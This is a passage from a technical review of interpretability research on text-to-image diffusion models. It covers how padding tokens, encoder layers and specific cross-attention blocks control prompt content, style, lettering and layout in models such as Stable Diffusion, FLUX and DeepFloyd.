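$E_{\text{prompt}}$ keeps the prompt and cleans the padding, and $E_{\text{pads}}$ does the reverse. The researchers ran 500 prompts with ten seeds each, so 5,000 pictures per condition, on six models. They compared each set of pictures with those from the full input using KID, a distance between two sets of images that is near zero when they look alike. Scores for five of the models are:

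| Model | Text encoder during image training | KID, prompt only | KID, padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX (schnell version) | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

Cleaning the padding changed almost nothing in three models with frozen encoders. The sixth model, Stable Diffusion XL, also has frozen encoders, and its images stay much the same even without any padding.

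The results differed for LDM, a forerunner of Stable Diffusion, and LLaMA-UNet, which joins the language model LLaMA to a U-Net. Their text encoders, trained to help produce images, learned to put information about the prompt into the padding. In LLaMA-UNet, the padding alone reproduced the usual pictures far better than the prompt alone. Most of the information was in the padding closest to the prompt. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP-Score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17.

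A further test ties this directly to training. LLaMA-UNet's developers had adapted LLaMA by adding a small set of extra weights. As the researchers reduced the strength of these weights, fewer padding tokens carried anything recognizable. The direction in which an encoder processes text cannot be the main cause, because LLaMA processes it from left to right and LDM's encoder, a version of BERT, processes it in both directions.

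### Why the end token matters and the padding does not

Yi and colleagues found that the tokens after a prompt's words have more influence than the words themselves in Stable Diffusion 1.5, yet *Padding Tone* found that Stable Diffusion 2 does not use its padding. Much of the conflict arises because the two models use different padding tokens. A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4's tokenizer settings on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the end-of-sequence token as the padding token. A short prompt therefore ends in dozens of end-of-sequence tokens, and Yi and colleagues swapped them all.

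Stable Diffusion 2 appears to use a different padding token. The file that lists the special tokens is 460 bytes in Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2* and 472 bytes in runwayml's *stable-diffusion-v1-5*. The end-of-sequence marker has 13 characters, so a one-character padding token would account exactly for the 12-byte difference. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the experiments. An appendix to *Padding Tone* tests the end-of-sequence token with clean padding everywhere else. The CLIP-Score was 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, against 0.33 for the full prompt, and 0.30 against 0.34 in XL. The padding-only pictures in Stable Diffusion 2 therefore cannot have included the end-of-sequence token, or they would have resembled the prompt.

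The two papers agree that, with CLIP, one end-of-sequence token carries most of the prompt's information, but it remains unclear how much its copies add in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Yi and colleagues repeated the words of each prompt so that fewer copies fitted into the 77 positions. The images then moved toward the prompt that supplied the words, which suggests that the number of copies matters. Their results also suggest that the earliest copies have the most influence. *STEDiff* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that later copies grow less similar to the first end-of-sequence token, and do so faster for complex prompts. Replacing only the first end-of-sequence token, and then only its copies, would show how much the copies add.

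### Which word tokens carry an object

Kaplan and colleagues used the same masking with clean padding to find which tokens carry a single object. They took 1,053 prompts, kept one token of an object's name at a time, and had a vision-language model judge whether the object appeared. In FLUX schnell, which uses T5, 89% of the objects and other items had at least one token that was enough by itself. That token could be anywhere in the name. For a pelican, which T5 splits into "pe", "lic" and "an", it was "lic", and for the Golden Gate Bridge it was "Gate". With Gemma and CLIP, which read from left to right, it was typically the last token, as expected.

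This agrees with the tracing result for the last subject token in CLIP, and it supports the conjecture that DeepFloyd had no such site because of its T5 encoder. But in SDXL-Turbo, 55% of the items had no sufficient token, partly because the method replaces the end-of-sequence token along with everything else, which removes CLIP's main summary of the prompt.

T5 processes text in both directions, which also causes errors. For "a pool by a table", FLUX draws a pool table, even when given only the vector for "pool". Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts with such misreadings. In 93% of them, the word's vector already carried the wrong meaning, while encoding the word with only its own modifiers gave the right one. Putting this clean vector back into the full prompt reduced misreadings from 94% to 14% in FLUX schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX dev. This is stronger evidence than the masking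 alone, because it shows that the text encoder causes the error and that the denoising network can draw the right thing when given the right vector.

### How a concept forms across the encoder's layers

All these experiments use the encoder's final output. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) examined its intermediate layers. They took all the token vectors from every fourth layer, passed them through the encoder's final normalization step, and used the denoising network to generate images from the result. They compared DeepFloyd, which uses T5, with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses OpenCLIP.

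In DeepFloyd, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16 of 24, objects with a colour at layers 16 to 20, and two objects with different colours only at layers 20 to 24. Earlier layers often produced the right objects in the wrong relation to each other. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, but rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only at the top layers.

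T5 tended to go from an animal to a mammal to the right species, whereas the first meaningful picture from Stable Diffusion's encoder was usually close to the final animal. In prompts with two nouns, Stable Diffusion's encoder usually started with the object named first. T5 more often started with the noun on which the other depends grammatically, even when that noun came second (51.6% of prompts, against 35.5% for the other noun).

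These results are compatible with the tracing experiments that pointed to the first self-attention layer of CLIP. Tracing restores an early activation and lets the remaining layers process it, while Diffusion Lens stops the encoder at that layer. An early activation can contain enough information for later layers to recover Van Gogh's style, even if the denoising network can't yet generate the style from it directly. Diffusion Lens may also detect concepts later than they appear, because the denoising network was trained only on the final layer's vectors. A concept might be present at layer 4 in a form the network can't use.

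### Padding as working memory during denoising

In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the text vectors change from block to block, so padding that is nearly empty after encoding can fill up later. *Padding Tone* tests this with a second intervention, which replaces tokens before every attention block at every denoising step. Two generations run side by side, one with the full prompt and one with nothing but padding, and supply the vectors for the mixture. The scores are for FLUX only:

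| Text vectors kept from the full run | CLIP-Score with the prompt | Similarity to the usual picture |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Prompt only | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding only | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Here the padding does affect the image, but mostly its look. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced an image with a cosy style that did not match the prompt well. Using only the prompt tokens does not lower the CLIP-Score, so the padding adds visual detail and is hardly needed for the main content. *Padding Tone* describes the padding as registers, positions where the network stores information for later use, and extends this conclusion to Stable Diffusion 3 without giving scores.

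FLUX's padding tokens hold almost no information after text encoding, so they must gain it during denoising, either from the word tokens or from the partly denoised image. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that individual padding tokens in a diffusion transformer still aligned with distinct image regions when the prompt was empty, which hints that the information comes from the image.

In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two routes directly, mainly in Alibaba's Qwen-Image. Its text encoder is a language model that takes input formatted as a conversation, so the software wraps each prompt in a chat template, which puts five tokens after the prompt's words. The encodings of these tokens can draw on the whole prompt but retain little of it. Li and colleagues averaged the encodings over 100 prompts and substituted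 the average in 40 others. The resulting pictures had a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals, although a few lost their object.

During denoising, the same five tokens receive most of the attention that image positions give to the text. Their share is 76% on short prompts, and the template's share is 92% in FLUX.2 and 67% in Krea 2 Turbo. High attention alone is weak evidence, as the empty start token in Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows, so Li and colleagues also blocked specific attention paths. Qwen-Image still drew an apple when the template tokens could not attend to the words, but the apple disappeared when they could not attend to the image positions in the first two blocks. Information about the object apparently passes from the words to the image positions in the first block, and from there to the template tokens in the second.

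Li and colleagues conclude that the template tokens maintain the object's identity, but one of their tests limits this claim. They copied the template tokens' queries, keys and values from a run for "a banana" into a run for "an apple". This soon ruined the apple but never produced a banana, so the image positions must hold part of the object's identity. The blocking and copying tests also used a single denoising step in a version of the model built for two, and the evidence is example pictures rather than scores over many prompts. The tests show that the template tokens can be necessary for an object without being enough to determine it.

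## Giving a few cross-attention layers a different prompt

Prompt swapping changes the text input to only a few cross-attention layers, whereas replacing a token's vector in the text encoder's output changes the input to all of them. For example, an experimenter can remove the name "Van Gogh" from the prompt used for two layers and keep it in the prompt used for the other fourteen. If the style disappears, those two layers control it. Basu and colleagues turned this idea into a search method, LocoGen, in 2024.

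### How the search works

LocoGen starts from $N$ pairs of prompts. The original prompt $T_i$ contains the concept, as in "a house in the style of Van Gogh". The target prompt $T'_i$ leaves it out, as in "a house in the style of a painting". For a model with $M$ cross-attention layers, the search runs as follows:

1. Choose a window width $m$ and start with the first $m$ layers.
2. Draw one picture per pair, giving the target prompt to the layers in the window and the original prompt to all the others.
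3. Average the CLIP-Scores of these pictures against the original prompts.
4. Move the window along by one layer and repeat until it reaches the last layer.
5. Keep the window with the lowest average. If even that window leaves the concept in the pictures, try a larger $m$.

If $I_i^{(j)}$ is the picture for pair $i$ when the window starts at layer $j$, the score of that window is

$$s_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIP-Score}\bigl(I_i^{(j)},T_i\bigr),\qquad j=0,\dots,M-m.$$

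For an outdated fact, the target prompt contains the corrected fact. The program then scores the pictures against $T'_i$ and keeps the window with the highest average score.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, so there are $16-2+1=15$ windows of width two. In an invented example, an experimenter uses 20 Van Gogh prompts, and the ordinary pictures score 0.31 on average. With one layer at a time, the lowest average is 0.28, and the swirling brushwork is still visible. With two layers at a time, most windows score about 0.30, but the window at layers 8 and 9 scores 0.21, and its pictures show plainly painted houses. The search stops there, after 31 windows and 620 pictures, without any training.

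Some window always has the lowest score, even if no narrow window controls the concept, so people need to look at the images. In a human study, participants judged 132 pairs of images, with and without the swap at the layers LocoGen had chosen, and confirmed the change in 92.58% of cases. This check is useful because LocoGen had chosen those layers using CLIP-Score. The study does not show how often a different window of the same width would have passed the same check.

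### Where the controlling layers are

The table gives the first layer of each window in the examples on Basu and colleagues' conference poster.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

If the layer numbers start at zero and follow the order in which the layers run, layer 6 in the smaller models is the middle block and layer 8 is near the start of the upsampling half. In XL, layer 45 would also be in the upsampling half, close to a block that other researchers have linked to style.

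In DeepFloyd IF, the controlling site changes with the prompt. The controlling window begins at layer 6 for "the British Monarch" and at layer 12 for "President of United States". Two style prompts, one about Monet and one about Van Gogh, also gave different sites, at layers 12 and 16. If each prompt has its own controlling layers, a method that averages over prompts can select a window that works well for none of them. Someone who wants to edit DeepFloyd would also have to repeat the search for every concept.

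OpenJourney has the same controlling layers as Stable Diffusion 1.5, but this is weak evidence that the architecture determines where control sits, because OpenJourney started with all of Stable Diffusion 1.5's weights. The European Open Source AI Index lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 as its base model. The company PromptHero fine-tuned that model on pictures from Midjourney, another image generator, and released OpenJourney in November 2022. The two models would probably share controlling layers even if architecture had no influence and the layers had ended up there by chance during the original training.

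Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a better test, since its U-Net has the same arrangement of 16 cross-attention layers but its developers trained it separately, with a different text encoder. Style again starts at layer 8, but objects start at layer 8 instead of 6, and facts at layer 7 instead of 6. So the architecture may well favour certain layers for style, while the evidence for objects and facts is weaker. Settling the question would require training the same network several times from different random weights and running LocoGen on each copy.

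### Lettering inside pictures

Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of test in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* to find the layers that determine which words appear on things like signs and book covers. Lettering suits this test well because a text-recognition program can read the words in the generated image, so the score doesn't depend on using CLIP to measure style.

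Their prompts came in pairs such as 'A sign that says "summer"' and 'A sign that says "spring"'. For each pair, they ran the model on the target prompt and saved the keys and values that each layer computed from the text. They then ran it on the source prompt and overwrote one layer's text keys and values with the saved ones. In Stable Diffusion XL, this has the same effect as giving that layer a different prompt. Overwriting the keys and values also works in Stable Diffusion 3, where the text vectors change from block to block.

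They tested every layer on 200 validation prompts and scored the characters in the resulting lettering against the target word. They kept the best layer and any others that came within a set margin of it:

| Model | Layers that control lettering | Layers tested | Share of the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 55, 56 and 57 | 70 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 17 | 22 | 0.21% |
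| Stable Diffusion 3 | 10 | 24 | 0.23% |

DeepFloyd has a single site for lettering, although its site for facts changes with the prompt. This may be because all lettering prompts require the same operation, copying a word into the picture, whereas drawing a king and drawing a president may have less in common.

Staniszewski and colleagues conclude that less than 1% of the parameters influence the lettering. However, their count for XL, 15.7 million, is exactly the size of $W_K$ and $W_V$ in three layers, where each matrix has 2,048 by 1,280 entries. These matrices bring the word into the image network. The count leaves out the weights that turn the word into strokes, in perspective and in the right colours, and those weights could be anywhere else in the model.

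Another experiment on XL varied the number of layers that received the target word. The character score runs from 0 to 1, and the similarity column measures how well the picture keeps the structure of the original:

| Layers with the target word | Score for the source word | Score for the target word | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
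| 55 and 56 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 55 to 57 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 54 to 63 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 34 to 63 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| All 70 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The score for the target word is 0.19 even without a swap because unrelated words share some letters. XL also spells badly, so replacing the prompt in every layer raises the score only to 0.34. Replacing it in just three layers gives 0.13 of that 0.15 gain and keeps much more of the picture. Replacing it in layer 55 alone damages the old word but hardly produces the new one, so a search limited to single layers could easily have dismissed that layer. Adding layer 56 produces most of the gain.

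The layers are also quite specialized. When the target prompt changed both the word and the scene, the image changed to match the new word but kept its original scene. In XL, the image's similarity to the original scene's description fell only from 0.727 to 0.724, and its similarity to the new scene's description rose only from 0.436 to 0.440.

Staniszewski and colleagues tried three uses for these layers. To improve XL's spelling, they trained small additional matrices on 74,285 pictures containing text. When they added these matrices to all cross-attention layers, the generated pictures lost much of their variety after about 20 passes through the data. When they added them only to layers 55 to 57, spelling kept improving and the pictures lost little variety. Other groups of three neighbouring layers gave clearly worse results, and some made the model's spelling worse than it was before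 training. This is independent evidence for the location because it comes from training rather than a swap.

Prompt-to-prompt is an earlier editing method that also works through cross-attention. When used to change a word in a picture, the swap produced better lettering than prompt-to-prompt on simple sign prompts in Stable Diffusion XL (0.34 against 0.29). In Stable Diffusion 3, a version of prompt-to-prompt adapted to that model spelled much better than the swap (0.90 against 0.68) but preserved less of the picture (0.58 against 0.74).

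They also used the swap to keep offensive words out of pictures. On 400 prompts containing such words, replacing the word at layer 10 of Stable Diffusion 3 reduced a toxicity score to 0.018. Replacing it in the whole prompt lowered the score slightly more, to 0.015, but changed more of the picture. In a small test with a man holding a sign, using politer wording in the whole prompt also made his face less angry. Using it only at layer 10 replaced the words on the sign but did not make his expression more neutral.

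To avoid having to save keys and values in newer models, other researchers have used a different substitute. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adapts LocoEdit, the closed-form edit that goes with LocoGen, to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Instead of using LocoGen's search, it sets the keys and values to zero in three neighbouring layers at a time and measures how far the CLIP-Score falls over 100 ordinary captions. The largest drops were at layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX. This finds layers that matter to prompts in general, which may have no special role in Van Gogh's style. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends comparing two similar prompts because this changes only the detail under study, whereas zeros remove everything a layer receives.

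### Restoring a concept and withholding it

Causal tracing by Basu and colleagues had found cross-attention layers mostly unimportant, but experiments with LocoGen found that these layers control style, objects and facts in the same kind of U-Net.

A made-up circuit in *How to use and interpret activation patching* helps reconcile these results. A language model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and produces the answer. If the prompt contains random words and the experimenter restores only the neuron, "Prize" comes back, because the neuron's clean output already reflects the earlier steps. If the experimenter restores only the head, "Prize" does not come back, because "Peace" is still missing. But corrupting either the head or the neuron in a clean run removes the answer. Restoring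 therefore finds a place where the model has already combined the information, while withholding finds every part that the answer depends on.

In the U-Net, cross-attention layers resemble the head because they bring in information from the prompt, while later residual and self-attention layers resemble the neuron. In *Interpretable Generative AI*, a set of slides on both methods, Basu reports that one residual layer in the second downward block was causal for all four attributes. That layer doesn't receive the prompt directly, but its saved output contains information that earlier layers and denoising steps took from the prompt.

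The two experiments differ in more than the direction of the test. Causal tracing restored one layer at a time and corrupted the prompt with noise, while LocoGen changed two or more layers and used an ordinary prompt. Repeating causal tracing with layers 8 and 9 restored together, and with "a painting" in place of the noisy name, would show how much of the disagreement remains without these differences.

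Withholding the name from a few layers can miss layers that compensate for one another. In some language models, when an experimenter disables an attention head, a backup head that is normally inactive performs much of its function. To find such layers, LocoGen would have to widen its window until it covered all of them. For style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a window of two layers was enough, so the other fourteen, which still received the name, evidently can't make up for the loss.

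The style may disappear for another reason. During the swap, layers 8 and 9 receive the prompt "a house in the style of a painting", which may push the picture toward a generic painted look that overrides what the other layers contribute. Giving the two layers a prompt that mentions no style, such as "a house", would help separate the two explanations.

The lettering and fact experiments provide evidence of more than necessity, because changing the prompt at a few layers adds something new to the picture. XL draws "spring" when only three of its 70 layers receive that word and the other 67 receive "summer", so the three layers supply the new word despite the competing one. Correcting a fact at a few layers likewise changes who appears as the British monarch. The style experiment only removes Van Gogh. The reverse swap would test whether layers 8 and 9 can add his style, by giving "Van Gogh"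 to those two layers and the plain prompt to the other fourteen.

### Whether the swap measures a direct effect

Basu and colleagues say LocoGen measures the direct effect of layers. This does not fit Pearl's definition, because LocoGen does not hold fixed the variables between those layers and the picture. When layers 8 and 9 receive the plain prompt, their outputs change, which changes the later layers, the latent at the end of the step, and then nearly everything in the steps that follow. If LocoGen held all of these at their values from the Van Gogh run, the picture would almost certainly still look like a Van Gogh.

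The same paper by Pearl defines a path-specific effect, which describes the swap much better. Let $Y(c_0,\dots,c_{15})$ be the picture's score when layer 0 receives the token vectors $c_0$, layer 1 receives $c_1$, and so on. With $c$ for the Van Gogh prompt and $c'$ for the plain one, LocoGen measures

$$Y(c,\dots,c,\underbrace{c',c'}_{\text{layers 8 and 9}},c,\dots,c)-Y(c,\dots,c).$$

The changed prompt enters the U-Net only through layers 8 and 9, and everything after them responds as usual. Pearl distinguishes between setting a mechanism's output and choosing its input. Causal tracing sets a layer's output to a saved value, while LocoGen chooses a layer's input. If "direct" means only that the experimenter changes the prompt input a layer receives, the word isn't misleading.

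The stricter reading matters when someone wants to compare layers or work out how much each contributes. Like direct and indirect effects, path-specific effects don't have to add up to the total effect in a nonlinear network. Changing the prompt in either of two windows might remove the whole style, or changing it in any one narrow window might leave the style intact even though changing it in all 16 layers removes it. So a large effect at layers 8 and 9 doesn't mean that they contribute most of the style and the other layers contribute the rest.

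### What a window of neighbouring layers can miss

LocoGen tests only groups of adjacent layers, which keeps the search short. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 15 windows of two layers but 120 possible pairs. Stable Diffusion XL has 66 windows of five layers, compared with about 12.1 million possible sets of five.

Testing only windows of consecutive layers could obscure where a concept is controlled if the layers responsible are far apart, which is plausible because skip connections link the U-Net's downward and upward halves. Suppose that layer 3 and layer 12 can each supply an object's shape. The shape would disappear only when a window included both, and so at least ten layers. Control would then appear to be spread across more than half of the cross-attention layers, when only two are responsible. Even a five-layer window that removes a concept may include layers that contribute nothing.

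Staniszewski and colleagues tested layers one by one, without requiring them to be adjacent, and the three they found in XL were adjacent anyway. This gives some support to the assumption that the layers that matter are adjacent, at least for lettering in one model. But like single-layer tracing, their method can miss layers that matter only in combination, as the weak result for layer 55 alone suggests.

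A compromise is to rank layers by their separate effects and add them one at a time until the concept changes. Staniszewski and colleagues did this for lettering style in Stable Diffusion 3, using the same sentences in handwritten, neon, graffiti and comic styles. Layer 10, which controls the wording, did not change the lettering style. The style changed only after at least seven of the 24 layers had received the new prompt, and by then the rest of the picture had also changed considerably.

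## Separating style from layout and content across U-Net blocks

Removing Van Gogh's name from two layers can show that those layers control his style, but not whether other aspects of the picture depend on other layers. Experimenters can test this by sending different information to different layers in the same run and seeing which source determines each aspect. If different layers control objects and colours, the picture should take its objects from one source and its colours from the other. These studies usually distinguish layout (the position and outline of objects), content (what the objects are) and style (colour, texture, material and mood), though their definitions vary.

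### Two prompts in one picture

In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) split the prompts "red cube" and "green lizard" between the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, giving one prompt to three layers around the middle of the U-Net and the other to the remaining 13. With "green lizard" in the middle layers, the model drew a red lizard, and with the prompts swapped, it drew a green cube. The three middle layers are 5, 6 and 7, counting from 0 in the order the layers run. Layer 6 works on an 8-by-8 grid, the smallest in the U-Net, and the other two work on a 16-by-16 grid.

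For a larger test, they built prompts such as "green bicycle, oil painting" from 13 objects, 11 colours and 7 styles, and drew 64 random pairs of prompts. They gave the second prompt of each pair to a growing set of layers, starting from the middle, while the other layers kept the first prompt. The sets were:

- no layers
- layer 6
- layers 5 and 6
- layers 5 to 7
- layers 4 to 7
- layers 4 to 8
- layers 4 to 9
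- all 16 layers

Voynov and colleagues made eight pictures for each pair and set, and used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched each object, colour and style word. Giving the new prompt to the low-resolution layers was enough to change the object, but the colour changed fully only when every layer had the new prompt. Style fell between the two, and they concluded that every layer contributes to it.

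The last step in this sequence adds ten layers at once, from both halves of the U-Net and two resolutions, so the colour result shows only that some of those ten layers matter. The style result is easier to compare with LocoGen, whose window for objects in Stable Diffusion 1.5 also starts at layer 6. LocoGen's two style layers, 8 and 9, are the last that Voynov and colleagues added before the jump to all 16. Both work on the 16-by-16 grid, so the high-resolution outer layers do not control painters' styles, at least, although the cube and the lizard might suggest otherwise.

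In a separate analysis of 2,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt, the low-resolution layers gave proportionally more attention to the object word, and the high-resolution layers gave more to words like "fluffy" or "retro". Attention alone is weaker evidence than a prompt swap, as the start token shows.

Voynov and colleagues also used the 16 inputs to teach the model new subjects. An older method, textual inversion, learns one new word vector from a few photographs of a subject, such as a particular teapot. Their extended version learns a different vector for each cross-attention layer. Users in a study preferred the extended version 76% to 24% for likeness to the subject and 73% to 27% for following the prompt, even though it took 500 training steps instead of 5,000. But 16 vectors can hold more detail than one, so this preference would be expected even if different layers did not control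 different attributes.

A better test is to mix two subjects. Voynov and colleagues gave layers 6 and 7 the vectors learned from a kitten and the other 14 layers the vectors learned from a decorated cup, and got a kitten shape with the cup's look. Using the shape subject's vectors in layer 5 as well made the result follow that subject's geometry more closely. They showed examples of these mixtures but didn't measure how well shape and look were separated, and they acknowledged that the separation was imperfect.

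### A reference picture for one block

Words describe styles poorly, so other researchers use a picture as the source of style. IP-Adapter, a small add-on network, turns CLIP's vector for a reference picture into a second set of keys and values, $K'$ and $V'$, at each cross-attention layer. The layer then computes

$$\text{output}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V+\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V'.$$

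The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the reference picture influences the new one. The style hardly shows if $\lambda$ is too low. Setting it too high causes content leakage, in which objects from the reference appear in the new picture and the prompt loses its influence.

In *InstantStyle*, Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024) looked for blocks of Stable Diffusion XL that respond mainly to the style of the reference. XL groups its cross-attention layers into 11 transformer blocks, and they compared pictures made by feeding the reference to different blocks. The two that stood out were up_blocks.0.attentions.1, which affected colour, material and atmosphere, and down_blocks.2.attentions.1, which affected structure and composition (both names come from the Diffusers software library). The researchers also call these the sixth and fourth blocks, which has confused some later discussion because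 the style block is the seventh when counting from one.

Wang and colleagues then set $\lambda$ to 1 in the style block and to 0 everywhere else. Both settings receive the same CLIP vector, which describes the reference's objects and style, so the improvement must come either from which parts of the vector the style block uses or from the smaller total amount of image information. The second explanation is less likely because some content still leaked, such as flowers on a dog's tail, when they fed the reference to all blocks and lowered the strength by hand. They needed no such tuning with the style block alone. Feeding the reference to the layout block as well brought back some of its content.

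Wang and colleagues also trained an adapter from scratch on 4 million captioned pictures, updating only the style blocks. The results looked much like those of the ordinary adapter with its other blocks switched off, so the finding does not depend on having trained the adapter in every block. However, they made all these judgments by eye. They published no scores or user study, and wrote that they "subjectively believe" the single style block works best.

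### Training two blocks on one picture

Frenkel, Vinker and colleagues identified the same style block with a different method in *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (2024). They first repeated the prompt experiment from *P+* in Stable Diffusion XL with 400 pairs of prompts, changing the prompt in one of the six largest transformer blocks at a time. Of these blocks, numbered 1 to 6, blocks 2 and 4 had the most influence on content, and block 5 had the most influence on colour.

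They then trained blocks on a single picture. Their method builds on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction $\Delta W$, the product of two thin matrices. The model then uses

$$W=W_0+\alpha\,\Delta W,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Frenkel and colleagues trained corrections only in blocks 4 and 5, with the uninformative prompt "A [v]", in which [v] is a placeholder for the new picture. Although nothing in the training told the blocks to divide the work, the correction in block 4 mostly captured the content and the one in block 5 mostly captured the style. A user can therefore combine block 4's correction from a picture of a dog with block 5's correction from a watercolour.

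To check the choice, they grouped the U-Net into eight parts, the six large blocks plus the high-resolution blocks at each end, and trained each part alone and every pair. Blocks 4 and 5 gave the best reconstructions, again judged by eye. Blocks 2 and 5 also reconstructed the picture well, but block 5 then learned details of the content that block 2 had missed, whereas it had learned mostly style from the same picture when paired with block 4. What a block learns therefore depends on which block is trained with it, which limits what training can show about where style and content are located.

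The published scores compare whole methods rather than choices of blocks. B-LoRA scored 0.881 for style and 0.790 for content on image similarity measured with DINO, an image network trained without labels. SWAG, a style-transfer method that does not use Stable Diffusion XL, scored almost the same (0.883 and 0.788), while StyTr2 kept more content (0.854) and less style (0.83). Frenkel and colleagues also collected 1,020 judgments from 34 people, who each compared B-LoRA with three other stylization methods on ten pairs of references. No participant compared blocks 4 and 5 with another pair, so the study cannot confirm where style and content are.

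### Counting to layer 45

LocoGen numbers the 70 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion XL one by one, while InstantStyle and B-LoRA name blocks. The supplement to B-LoRA gives the sizes needed to connect them. Six of the 11 blocks have ten layers each and the other five have two each, so the total is $6\times10+5\times2=70$. Numbering the layers from zero in the order in which they run gives this map:

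| Block | Layers | What the experiments link to it |
|---|---|---|
| down_blocks.1, attentions 0 and 1 | 0–3 | |
| down_blocks.2.attentions.0 | 4–13 | |
| down_blocks.2.attentions.1 | 14–23 | Layout (Wang and colleagues); content (Frenkel and colleagues, block 2) |
| mid_block.attentions.0 | 24–33 | |
| up_blocks.0.attentions.0 | 34–43 | Content (Frenkel and colleagues, block 4) |
| up_blocks.0.attentions.1 | 44–53 | Style (Wang and colleagues; Frenkel and colleagues, block 5) |
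| up_blocks.0.attentions.2 | 54–63 | Lettering (Staniszewski and colleagues) |
| up_blocks.1, attentions 0 to 2 | 64–69 | |

Layer 45, where LocoGen's style window starts, is the second layer of the style block. If the window is no longer than nine layers, it stays inside the block, and three different interventions, on the prompt, on a reference picture and on the weights, would all place style in the same seventh of XL's cross-attention layers. Layer 15 would fall in the layout block, but none of LocoGen's poster examples for XL has a window starting there.

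The agreement holds only if Basu and colleagues numbered the layers in the order they run. Diffusers lists the attention modules of a U-Net with the middle block last, and numbering them in that order would put layer 45 in up_blocks.0.attentions.2, the block after the style block. Staniszewski and colleagues almost certainly used the running order, since the ranges they tested, 54 to 63 and 34 to 63, match the boundaries in the table exactly, but no comparable check exists for LocoGen.

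Even if the numbering matches, the results differ on where content is controlled. LocoGen's windows for objects and facts also start at layer 45, but B-LoRA places content in blocks 2 and 4. The block containing layer 45 may control more than style. The discrepancy may also come from the metric, because LocoGen looks for the largest change in CLIP-Score. An image of a well-known character could score much lower if the character lost its colours and markings, even if its outline stayed the same.

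*P+* found that in Stable Diffusion 1.4, low-resolution layers determined the object and high-resolution layers contributed to its colour. In XL, all six large blocks work at the lowest resolution, including the four linked to layout, content, style and lettering, so resolution cannot distinguish these four. They differ in when they run within each denoising step and in whether they belong to the downward or upward half of the U-Net.

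### Keeping the layout of an existing picture

The experiments so far change what comes in through cross-attention. Layout can also come from the image positions, since the same prompt for a horse gives a different pose when the starting noise changes. Tumanyan, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation*, copied activations from one picture's run into another's to find which ones determine the pose. They studied the upward half of the U-Net, which they call the decoder, in an early version of Stable Diffusion.

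They took 20 pictures of human-like figures, from photographs to drawings, and extracted each decoder layer's features about halfway through denoising. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features vary most. The first layer did little more than separate the figure from the background. At layer 4, the legs, torso and head each had similar values across all the pictures, despite large differences in clothing and medium. Later layers increasingly reflected fine detail.

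Copying layer 4's features into a run with a new prompt did not preserve the pose well enough. Copying the features of layers 4 to 11 did, but the red shirt and blue jeans of the original also began to show. Tumanyan and colleagues solved this by copying features only at layer 4 and copying self-attention maps in the decoder layers. They took the map $A$ (the softmax shares) from the guidance picture and left the values $V$ to the new run:

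$$\text{output}=A_{\text{guide}}\,V_{\text{new}}$$

The map can group all the positions on a pair of trousers without encoding the trousers' blue color. Copying the maps without layer 4's features preserved the pose poorly because nothing linked the parts of the old picture to the parts of the new one. Removing either the features or the maps also worsened the structure scores on a benchmark of 148 picture-prompt pairs.

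This may be why causal tracing could recover style by restoring a self-attention layer. It copied the layer's whole output, including the values, whereas Tumanyan and colleagues copied only the attention map.

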